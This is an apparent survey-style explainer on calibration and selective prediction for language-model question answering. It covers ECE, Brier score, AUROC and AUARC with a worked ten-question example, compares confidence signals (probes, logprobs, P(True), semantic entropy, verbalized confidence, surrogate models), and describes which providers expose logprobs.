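# Calibration and selective prediction in question answering across language model families

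## What calibration and selective prediction measure

A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a number assigned to each answer, with higher scores meant to indicate that the answer is more likely to be right. Calibration is how closely these scores match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Selective prediction means answering only when the score passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Both ideas are decades older than language models, and most of the measures come from weather forecasting and image classification with little change.

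Confidence scores are useful because a system can respond to a low one by withholding the answer, flagging it for a person to check, or passing the question to a stronger and more expensive model. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the stated confidence of 15 recent models, adds that a system can also reserve extra computation for the questions that need it. In such a system, a wrong answer does little damage unless its score is high, in which case it goes straight to the user.

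The score rates a particular answer, which is different from rating the question as a whole. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates the difference with the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Either 2017 or 2018 is acceptable, because the game that ended the 2017 season was played in February 2018. A model that answers "2017" half the time and "2018" the other half is uncertain about the question, but each answer may be right. In the paper's experiments, scores computed for individual answers generally predicted their correctness better than a single score for the whole question.

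### Models and question sets

The evidence on confidence scores comes from both old and new models. A base model is trained only to predict text. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions and please users, and a reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. If a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, anyone can run it and read the probability it assigns to each piece of text. Users of a closed model get only what the developer's programming interface returns.

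| Family | Developer | Year | Version | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Meta | 2022 | base | yes |
| LLaMA | Meta | 2023 | base | yes |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | base and chat | yes |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | base and chat | yes |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | base and chat | yes |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | base and chat, with a reasoning mode | yes |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 2025 | chat, with reasoning | yes |
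| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 2023 | chat | no |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2023 | chat | no |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2025 | chat, with reasoning | no |
| Claude 4 to 4.6 | Anthropic | 2025–2026 | chat, with reasoning | no |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 | Google | 2025–2026 | chat, with reasoning | no |

Each row covers a range of model sizes. Llama 2, for instance, comes with 7, 13 or 70 billion weights, and the different sizes can behave quite differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey, covering 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion weights. Published tests lag behind model releases, and the closed models in the last three rows are no longer their developers' newest.

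Five question sets recur in the tests:

- TriviaQA holds trivia questions, which the model answers from memory with no document to consult ("closed-book").
- Natural Questions is also closed-book in these tests, and harder; its questions are ones that people typed into Google.
- CoQA holds questions from a conversation about a passage, and the model has the passage in front of it ("open-book").
- MMLU holds multiple-choice questions with four options, in 57 subjects.
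- MMLU-Pro, from June 2024, is a harder successor that mixes reasoning subjects such as mathematics and physics with knowledge subjects such as law and history.

Measuring calibration or selective prediction requires deciding which answers are right. For multiple-choice questions, this means comparing letters. Free-text answers are harder to grade because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece". Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade each reply against a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.7 as right. When they checked these grades by hand, about 95% were correct. Every measure below assumes the grades are correct, so a gap of two or three percentage points between models on a dataset like TriviaQA could come from the grader if one model's style of answering happens to suit it better.

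### Calibration and error ranking

Take a test of *N* questions. Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence in answer *i*, between 0 and 1, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that for every confidence level *p*

$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with a hundred predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The paper made calibration a prominent topic in deep learning by showing that an older, smaller image classifier had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a newer, more accurate one was far too confident.

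No finite test can check the definition exactly. Scores can take any value, and a particular value such as 0.8137 may occur once or never. The usual way round this is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and to compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Plotted against each other, the two give a reliability diagram, on which a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many answers sit in each bin, though, and a dramatic departure from the diagonal may rest on a handful of them. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

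$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. The best possible value is zero.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

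$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time has an expected score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use that figure as their baseline, and five of their 15 models did worse.

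Error ranking, also called discrimination, is a different property. It is how well a score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name left over from signal detection. The curve itself can stay in the background, because the area has a plain meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counted as half:

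$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

Good calibration does not guarantee good error ranking, or the reverse. If a model's confidence in every answer equals its average accuracy on the test, that confidence does not help a user identify which answers to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that such a model can still look well calibrated. Across their 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that good calibration did not necessarily go with good error ranking, and they recommend reporting more than one measure.

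### The reject option

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, date it to a 1957 paper and credit Chow's 1970 paper with the general relation between error and rejection: the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate rises. Chow assigned a penalty to abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for an abstention, the best policy is to abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.25. This policy requires a known penalty and true probabilities, and in practice both may be missing. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the reject option to deep networks without the penalty, since it is hard to choose one for cases such as an autopilot handing over to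 a driver. Instead, the user sets a tolerable error rate, and a procedure looks for the threshold on the classifier's confidence score that keeps errors below that rate while rejecting as little as possible. One of their image classifiers had an error rate of 6.5% when it had to label every image, and below 1% on the remaining images when it could abstain on about a fifth of them. They also observed that the score need not be a probability for this purpose, as long as it ranks the images sensibly.

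Two quantities describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accepted error (the literature's "selective risk") is the share of wrong answers among those it lets through. For a threshold *θ*, with **1**[·] equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \theta]$$

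$$\mathrm{accepted\ error}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i (1 - z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \theta]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \theta]}$$

Either figure is meaningless alone. A system can reach an accepted error of zero by answering one easy question and refusing the rest.

An operator might assign a penalty to each abstention, as Chow did, cap the error among accepted answers and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three problems have the same kind of solution, which is to accept cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off, reject those above it, and, where necessary, choose at random with a suitable probability for cases exactly on it. Only the position of the cut-off differs, and finding it is a separate task. A score used for selective prediction therefore only needs to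 sort answers in the same order as their true risk of error, and it can be on any scale.

AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, sums up performance over all cut-offs. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest. Compute the accuracy of the top one, of the top two, and so on down to the whole set, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{AUARC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{(j)}$$

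where *z*₍ⱼ₎ is the outcome of the answer in place *j*. A random score gives, on average, the plain accuracy of the model, and the ceiling is the value for a score that puts every right answer first. AUARC is easier to interpret than AUROC, which is why Lin and colleagues preferred it, but the floor and the ceiling both move with accuracy, so a high AUARC may just mean a model that is seldom wrong.

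A system runs at one rejection rate at a time, so an average over all rates can hide which model is better at the rate in use. Nadeem and colleagues compared classifiers on simulated gene-expression data and found that the curves of accuracy against rejection rate often cross. In one case, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest about 85% when neither could abstain, but the random forest was more accurate when half of the cases were rejected. Someone who picks a model by its accuracy without abstention and adds abstention afterwards can therefore end up with the less accurate model.

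### Ten questions, two models

In a small example, two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. The example holds accuracy equal because ECE and the Brier score shift with accuracy alone, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Model A attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Model B attaches 0.9 to each of its seven right answers and 0.8 to each of its three wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) used Model B's two confidence values in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* to illustrate how miscalibrated confidence can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

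| Measure | Best direction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | low | 0 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | low | 0.21 | 0.199 |
| AUROC | high | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUARC | high | 0.70 | 0.935 |

All ten of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. With ten bins of equal width, Model B's two confidence values, 0.9 and 0.8, fall in separate bins. The seven answers at 0.9 are all right, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, and the three at 0.8 are all wrong, a gap of 0.8. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which most people would call very poor calibration.

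AUROC ranks the two models in the opposite order. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Model B scores the right answer higher in all 21, so its AUROC is 1, while Model A ties in all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUARC averages the accuracy of the top one through the top ten answers. For Model B, accuracy is 1 through the top seven, then 7/8, 7/9 and 7/10 as the wrong answers are included, which gives an AUARC of about 0.935, the highest possible with three errors in ten. Model A's ties make the order arbitrary, so the answers kept are right 70% of the time on average, and its expected AUARC is 0.7.

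For Model B, a threshold of 0.85 gives 70% coverage and zero accepted error. For Model A, any threshold up to 0.7 accepts every answer, including the three errors, and any higher threshold accepts none. The coin toss of Franc and colleagues could reduce Model A's coverage to 50%, but its expected accepted error would still be 30%. Model B is therefore ideal for abstention and Model A is useless for it, even though Model A has a perfect ECE and Model B a very poor one.

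Models A and B have nearly the same Brier score, even though their errors are of different kinds. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. The refinement part is the error that remains because right and wrong answers share the same stated confidence. For Model A, the calibration part is zero and the refinement part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For Model B, the refinement part is zero and the calibration part is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.199.

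The distinction matters in practice because calibration error like Model B's can be repaired. Multiplying each of its scores by ten and subtracting eight turns 0.9 into 1 and 0.8 into 0. ECE drops from 0.31 to zero and the Brier score also falls to zero, but AUROC, AUARC and the set of answers accepted by a well-placed threshold stay the same. Halving the original scores to 0.45 and 0.4 instead raises ECE to 0.505, again with no change in AUROC. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for this reason, since the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. Finding the right rescaling takes labelled answers, and a real test would need many more than ten. Rescaling cannot separate Model A's correct answers from its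 wrong ones, because they all have the same score of 0.7.

Anyone who reads a confidence score as a probability, whether in a penalty calculation or on a user's screen, needs calibration. Under Chow's penalties of 1 for an error and 0.25 for an abstention, an operator who takes the scores at face value abstains when the implied chance of error is above 25%. Model B's scores imply error chances of 10% and 20%, so the system gives all ten answers, and the three errors bring a total penalty of 3. Model A's score implies an error chance of 30%, so the system abstains all ten times, for a total penalty of 2.5. Model A has the lower penalty even though its score is useless for ranking errors and Model B's ranking is perfect. Rescaling Model B's scores, or setting the threshold from labelled answers, would lead to three abstentions and reduce its penalty to 0.75. An operator who sets the threshold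 from labelled answers can therefore manage with error ranking.

The figure of 0.31 also depends on the bins. With four bins of width 0.25 instead of ten, both of Model B's values land in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.87 and the accuracy 0.7. ECE falls to 0.17 because the underconfidence on the right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. Two bins of five answers each, known as equal-mass binning, give 0.27 for the same answers and scores, so an ECE reported without its binning is hard to compare with any other. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the trade-off on real tests. Using few bins hides errors by averaging them away, while using many leaves some bins nearly empty and makes the estimate noisy. Equal-mass bins have lower bias than equal-width ones, but equal-width bins, usually ten of them, remain the common default.

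The problem is worse when language models state their own confidence, because they use few distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and versions of Llama 4 and Qwen3, for a confidence between 0 and 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most frequent values covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and the Llama 4 models most often gave 90. Most bins are then empty or nearly empty, so a reported ECE may depend mainly on two or three bins.

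Clumping also prevents a threshold from separating correct and incorrect answers that share a score. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of exactly 100 for 68.4% of the answers, averaged over three question sets. Even the strictest threshold, 100, would therefore accept more than two thirds of the answers, including any errors that received that score.

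## Getting a confidence score from open and closed models

The confidence percentages that a language model states tend to cluster around a few values because the model has to express its confidence in a few characters of text. Signals from earlier in the computation are finer-grained, but fewer people have access to them. The model converts a question into layers of internal numbers, called activations, and uses the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Users of a model with public weights can read all of these numbers, while customers of a closed model get the text and sometimes the probabilities.

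### Activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the answer is right. The simplest version is a logistic regression. If *h* is the list of activations at the last token of the answer, the score is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and training on graded answers supplies the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. The expense is in the grading, and every new model needs its own probe, since the same position in *h* means different things in different models.

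A probe may also learn the quirks of its training questions and fail on other questions. Other trained predictors have this problem too. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the chance that they could answer a question, without considering a particular answer. The predictions were good and carried over in part to new tasks, but the models struggled with calibration on those tasks. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports a more severe failure. Across three small open models, its supervised baseline, RouteLLM, had an average AUROC of 0.662 on MMLU-Pro but 0.546 on TriviaQA, not far above chance. The models' own token probabilities, which needed no training, scored 0.681 on MMLU-Pro and 0.782 on TriviaQA.

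### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the easy case. The prompt asks for a letter, and the score is the probability of the chosen letter as the next token, usually as a share of the probability of all the letters on offer:

$$c = \frac{p(\text{chosen letter})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B}) + p(\text{C}) + p(\text{D})}$$

Programming interfaces return the natural logarithm of each probability, called the logprob, so a logprob of −0.22 means a probability of about 0.80. The model computes this score as it answers, so no extra generation is needed. In multiple-choice questions, the score is unreliable when the model is more likely to begin with a word such as "The" than with an answer letter, because the letters then split the small probability that remains, and their relative probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. If the model writes out its reasoning before giving the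 letter, the letter's probability is conditional on that reasoning and reflects only the final step of choosing a letter.

A free-text answer has many tokens. The probability of the whole answer *s* to question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *L* tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. That product penalizes length: two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, or length-normalized sequence probability:

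$$c = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Both answers now score 0.9. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a ten-token sentence contains a year with a probability of 0.2 and nine routine tokens at 0.99, it scores 0.84, which looks fairly safe. The score also combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Olympia, but spread it over a dozen ways of writing the sentence.

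P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, avoids the phrasing problem by turning the answer into a true-or-false question. A second prompt contains the original question and the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token, often divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This requires one more short call. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on true-or-false questions in the right format, and that P(True) improved when the prompt also showed the model many of its own sampled answers. However, the same gap in knowledge can lead a model to give a wrong answer and then assign a high probability to that answer being true.

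P(True), which reads the probability of the model's verdict, can work better than asking the model for a percentage. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had one open model, Qwen3-32B, check the actions of software agents (programs in which a language model calls tools or writes code). With the model and the content of the prompt fixed, switching from a stated number between 0 and 100 to the probability of the verdict token raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. The gain was 0.02 on the sixth, where the main error was missing parameters, which this kind of verdict cannot detect.

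### Repeated samples

Without any probabilities, an operator can still ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, counts matching meanings instead of identical strings. The procedure is to

1. sample several answers to the same question;
2. group the answers that mean the same in the context of the question;
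3. compute the entropy of the distribution over groups.

For the second step a separate language-inference model checks pairs of answers. Two answers share a meaning if each one entails the other. In a hand check of 300 generations, this test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. For the third step, with *p*ₖ as the probability of group *k*,

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

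The original version computes *p*ₖ from the sequence probabilities of the answers in the group, which again requires logprobs. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later, discrete version, from Farquhar and colleagues in 2024, that uses the frequency of each group instead. This version needs only text, so it works on closed models.

Take five sampled answers that split 3, 1 and 1 by meaning. The frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is

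$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

One confidence score comes from sampling five answers, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy across the groups in nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The entropy ranges from 0 when all five answers agree to ln 5, about 1.61, when all five differ in meaning. High entropy means low confidence, so an operator has to flip the sign before applying a confidence threshold. To rate a single answer instead of the whole question, the operator can use the share of samples in that answer's group. If three answers agree and the other two each differ, the majority answer scores 0.6 and each of the others scores 0.2. Five samples can split into groups in only seven ways, so many questions get the same entropy score.

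Semantic entropy requires generating several full answers instead of one, then comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough, though 20 answers can require up to 190 pairwise comparisons. The entailment test used to group answers by meaning is also fragile. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which a different order of information, or one extra correct detail, made the test fail on answers with the same core meaning. If the test wrongly separates one of five agreeing answers from the rest, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50. That paper proposes averaging the similarity of answer pairs instead of sorting answers into groups, and Lin and colleagues build similarity graphs for much the same reason.

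A more basic failure occurs when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because semantic entropy scores that answer as perfectly confident. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. Repeated answers are then identical, barring small numerical differences, so sampling adds no information and every error is scored as perfectly confident.

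Some recent models give nearly identical outputs to repeated requests even when the temperature isn't set to zero. When Zhao and colleagues repeated requests to two sizes of a closed model, 94–96% of the tool calls were identical, and agreement among five samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. On a family of open models with more varied output, the same method reached 0.76 to 0.81. Tool calls leave less room for variation than prose does, but *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* found a similar weakness on MMLU-Pro, where agreement among samples scored 0.504 for Qwen-2.5-7B, against 0.714 for the model's token probabilities. Raising the temperature might help, but customers cannot always do that. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning.

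### Confidence in words

Verbalized confidence needs only one answer from the model, plus a handful of extra tokens for the score. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) asked a model to pick one of the valid choices and add a score between 0 and 1. The prompt explained that scores near 0 mean less confidence. They tried 24 prompts, including ones with written reasoning, a follow-up question, or categories such as "not sure" in place of numbers, and found only small differences.

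The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Averaged over 12 question sets, its AUROC was 0.65 for GPT-4, 0.64 for Claude 1.3, 0.548 for Llama 2 70B and 0.515 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2's answer probabilities did better, at 0.738. Part of the gap arises because stated scores cluster on a few values. GPT-4 used eight distinct values in the whole study and gave 0.9 on half of the questions, whereas Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 distinct values. Raising the temperature or telling the model that it was fine to be less sure did not help, because accuracy fell.

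Other early evidence on stated confidence was mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) cites Tian and colleagues (2023) among those who found it useful for question answering, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) for finding that models are systematically overconfident when they state it. Hsiao's own tests, in which newer GPT models judge other texts, favored stated confidence over logprobs, reversing the earlier preference.

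An answer can also express doubt without a number. "It was probably 1912" sounds less sure than "It was 1912", and a second model can rate how confident the wording is. Tao and colleagues included this signal in their survey of 80 models. Rating takes one call to a cheap model and works on old transcripts whose prompts didn't ask for confidence. But it measures tone, so an instruction to write crisply can remove the hedges without correcting the errors. Two rating models may also score "probably" differently, so replacing the rater can shift every score.

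### What each provider exposes

Anyone with the hardware to run a model with public weights, such as OPT, the Llama models, Qwen3 or GPT-OSS, can get every signal above. With closed models, users can generally get sampled answers and confidence stated in words. They can't get activations, and access to logprobs depends on the release. The table combines Hsiao's survey with OpenAI's guide.

| Model | Logprobs | Alternatives per token |
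|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | up to 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | no | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | in some configurations | up to 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | only with reasoning off | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | up to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | – |
| Claude, all versions | no | – |

According to the guide, developers using GPT-6 should drop logprobs from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra does not support logprobs. With the other three models, an operator who wants probabilities has to turn reasoning off, and the probabilities then describe the model in that mode only. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, from 17 November 2026, does not mention logprobs.

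Logprob support can also change while the model's name stays the same. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that requests for GPT-5.2's logprobs had worked until a few days earlier but now failed. Another user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still returned the logprob of the chosen token, but gave a server error when the request asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives while GPT-5.4 mini failed, which does not match Hsiao's limit of five. With only five alternatives per token, the denominator in the letter formula always omits some of MMLU-Pro's ten options.

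Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, but Google later withdrew them. Hsiao says in one place that the withdrawal began with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in another that it began with 3.0 Pro. The discrepancy may have arisen because previews of both models returned logprobs until one day they stopped, according to a user in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

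According to Hsiao, no Claude model has ever returned logprobs. A safety check built on a closed model's logprobs therefore relies on a feature that one large provider has never offered, another has withdrawn, and a third restricts on its newer models.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

In November 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude 1.3 returned probabilities, so Shrivastava and colleagues used probabilities from a surrogate model, Llama 2 70B. They gave each question to GPT-4 and Llama 2 separately, then used the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer. Llama 2 did not receive GPT-4's answer, and the two models could choose different options.

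The 12 question sets were TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MedQA and eight MMLU subjects, with up to 250 questions from each. The main measure was selective AUC, also called AUARC. Its floor for GPT-4 was the model's plain accuracy, 73.5%.

| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Selective AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-4 | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 70B's probability | 82.1% | 65.7% |
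| Stated by GPT-4, pooled over five samples | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| Mixture of stated score and Llama 2's probability | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Mixture using the pooled stated score | 84.6% | 74.1% |

The surrogate beat GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 sets by selective AUC, but its average gain was 1.6 points, and the two nearly tied on AUROC. A perfect ranking at 73.5% accuracy would have a selective AUC of about 96%, so the best score in the table is about halfway between random and perfect ranking. The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 Turbo far more, raising its selective AUC from 59.0% to about 72%, because that model's stated confidence was nearly useless.

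The mixture is a weighted average, (1 − *α*) times the stated score plus *α* times the surrogate's. For GPT-4 the best *α* was 0.4, chosen for its average performance on these same tasks, which inflates the result a little. But an *α* of just 0.001 gave 83.0%. A weight that small can do little more than break ties, so most of the benefit came from ranking the many answers to which GPT-4 had given the same score.

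A weaker model's probabilities can help predict GPT-4's errors because the two models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation in correctness was 0.39 between GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and 0.19 between GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, which was also the weaker surrogate. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 is good at identifying difficult questions even when it cannot answer them. The method therefore estimates how hard a question is, and it cannot catch GPT-4's errors on questions that are easy for Llama 2. It should also get worse as the main model improves relative to the surrogate, because more of the questions that are hard for the surrogate will be easy for the main model.

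The tests on newer models concern agents instead of question answering, and the surrogate now scores the other model's output. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected runs of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3 on software, office and other long tasks. Their surrogate score was the length-normalized probability of the agent's final action. The score looked well calibrated but ranked successes above failures at close to chance, much like Model A in the ten-question example. This may be because the last step of a long task can be predictable whether or not an earlier step went wrong.

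Zhao and colleagues had better results with a more careful readout. One of their scores takes the log-probability of the values in a tool call and subtracts the log-probability of the same values with the user's request removed, so that values which are likely in any context don't raise the score. On one set of tool calls, this score's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than that of stated confidence for three models outside the near-deterministic family. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, a large open model's P(True)-style verdict reached an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the confidence stated by the model that wrote the code. Pooled over five other datasets, however, a smaller surrogate's verdict beat stated confidence by only 0.022.

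If graded answers are available, an operator can also train the outside scorer. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on responses from seven language models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on held-out responses from those models and also transferred to thirteen models it had not seen. A version with 0.8 billion weights did as well as the largest, and each score takes one pass through the scorer. The 0.862 is not comparable with the 65.7% for Llama 2 and GPT-4 because the questions and models differ.

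### Access, cost and weakness

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | weights | almost none, after training on graded answers | may fail on new kinds of question |
| Answer-letter probability | logprobs | none | multiple choice only |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | logprobs | none | dilutes the token that matters; depends on phrasing |
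| P(True) | logprobs | one short call | the model may endorse its own error |
| Semantic entropy, by frequency | text | several full answers plus comparisons | misses repeated errors; useless at temperature zero |
| Verbalized confidence | text | a few tokens | few distinct values, often too high |
| Hedging rated by a second model | text | one call to the rater | measures tone |
| Surrogate's probability for its own answer | text, plus an open model | one pass through the surrogate | rates the question and never sees the answer |

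## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Published comparisons often rank models by the ECE or Brier score of one of these signals, but such rankings are hard to interpret when the models differ in accuracy. A model that makes fewer mistakes usually gets a lower ECE and Brier score, even if its confidence is no more useful for identifying the mistakes it does make.

### How accuracy alone changes the scores

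Yang and colleagues derive the effect from a simple case. Suppose a model attaches the same confidence *q* to every answer and gets a share *a* of them right. All the answers fall in one bin, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|$$

Each right answer adds (1 − *q*)² to the Brier total and each wrong one adds *q*², which gives

$$\mathrm{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If *q* is above 0.5, the factor 1 − 2*q* is negative, so the Brier score falls as accuracy rises. ECE also falls as long as the model is overconfident. For example, suppose two models always state 0.9, but one is right on 80% of the questions and the other on 60%. The 80% model has an ECE of 0.1 and a Brier score of 0.17, while the 60% model has an ECE of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.33. Yet both have an AUROC of 0.5, like Model A in the ten-question example.

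Real models vary their confidence, but the effect remains. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with mean *μ*₁, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean *μ*₀. The Brier score is still a straight-line function of accuracy. If every bin is overconfident, so is ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mu_0 - a(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

With mean confidence of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, each extra ten points of accuracy take 0.09 off the ECE.

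The Brier score depends on accuracy even when calibration is perfect. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the score into three terms. The first is the calibration part from the ten-question example. The other two make up the refinement part, which is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy, minus a "resolution" term that grows as accuracy varies more between confidence levels. The accuracy term, *a*(1 − *a*), is 0.24 for the 60% model and 0.16 for the 80% model, which accounts for half of the difference between their Brier scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore treats that term as comparable only within one model and one dataset.

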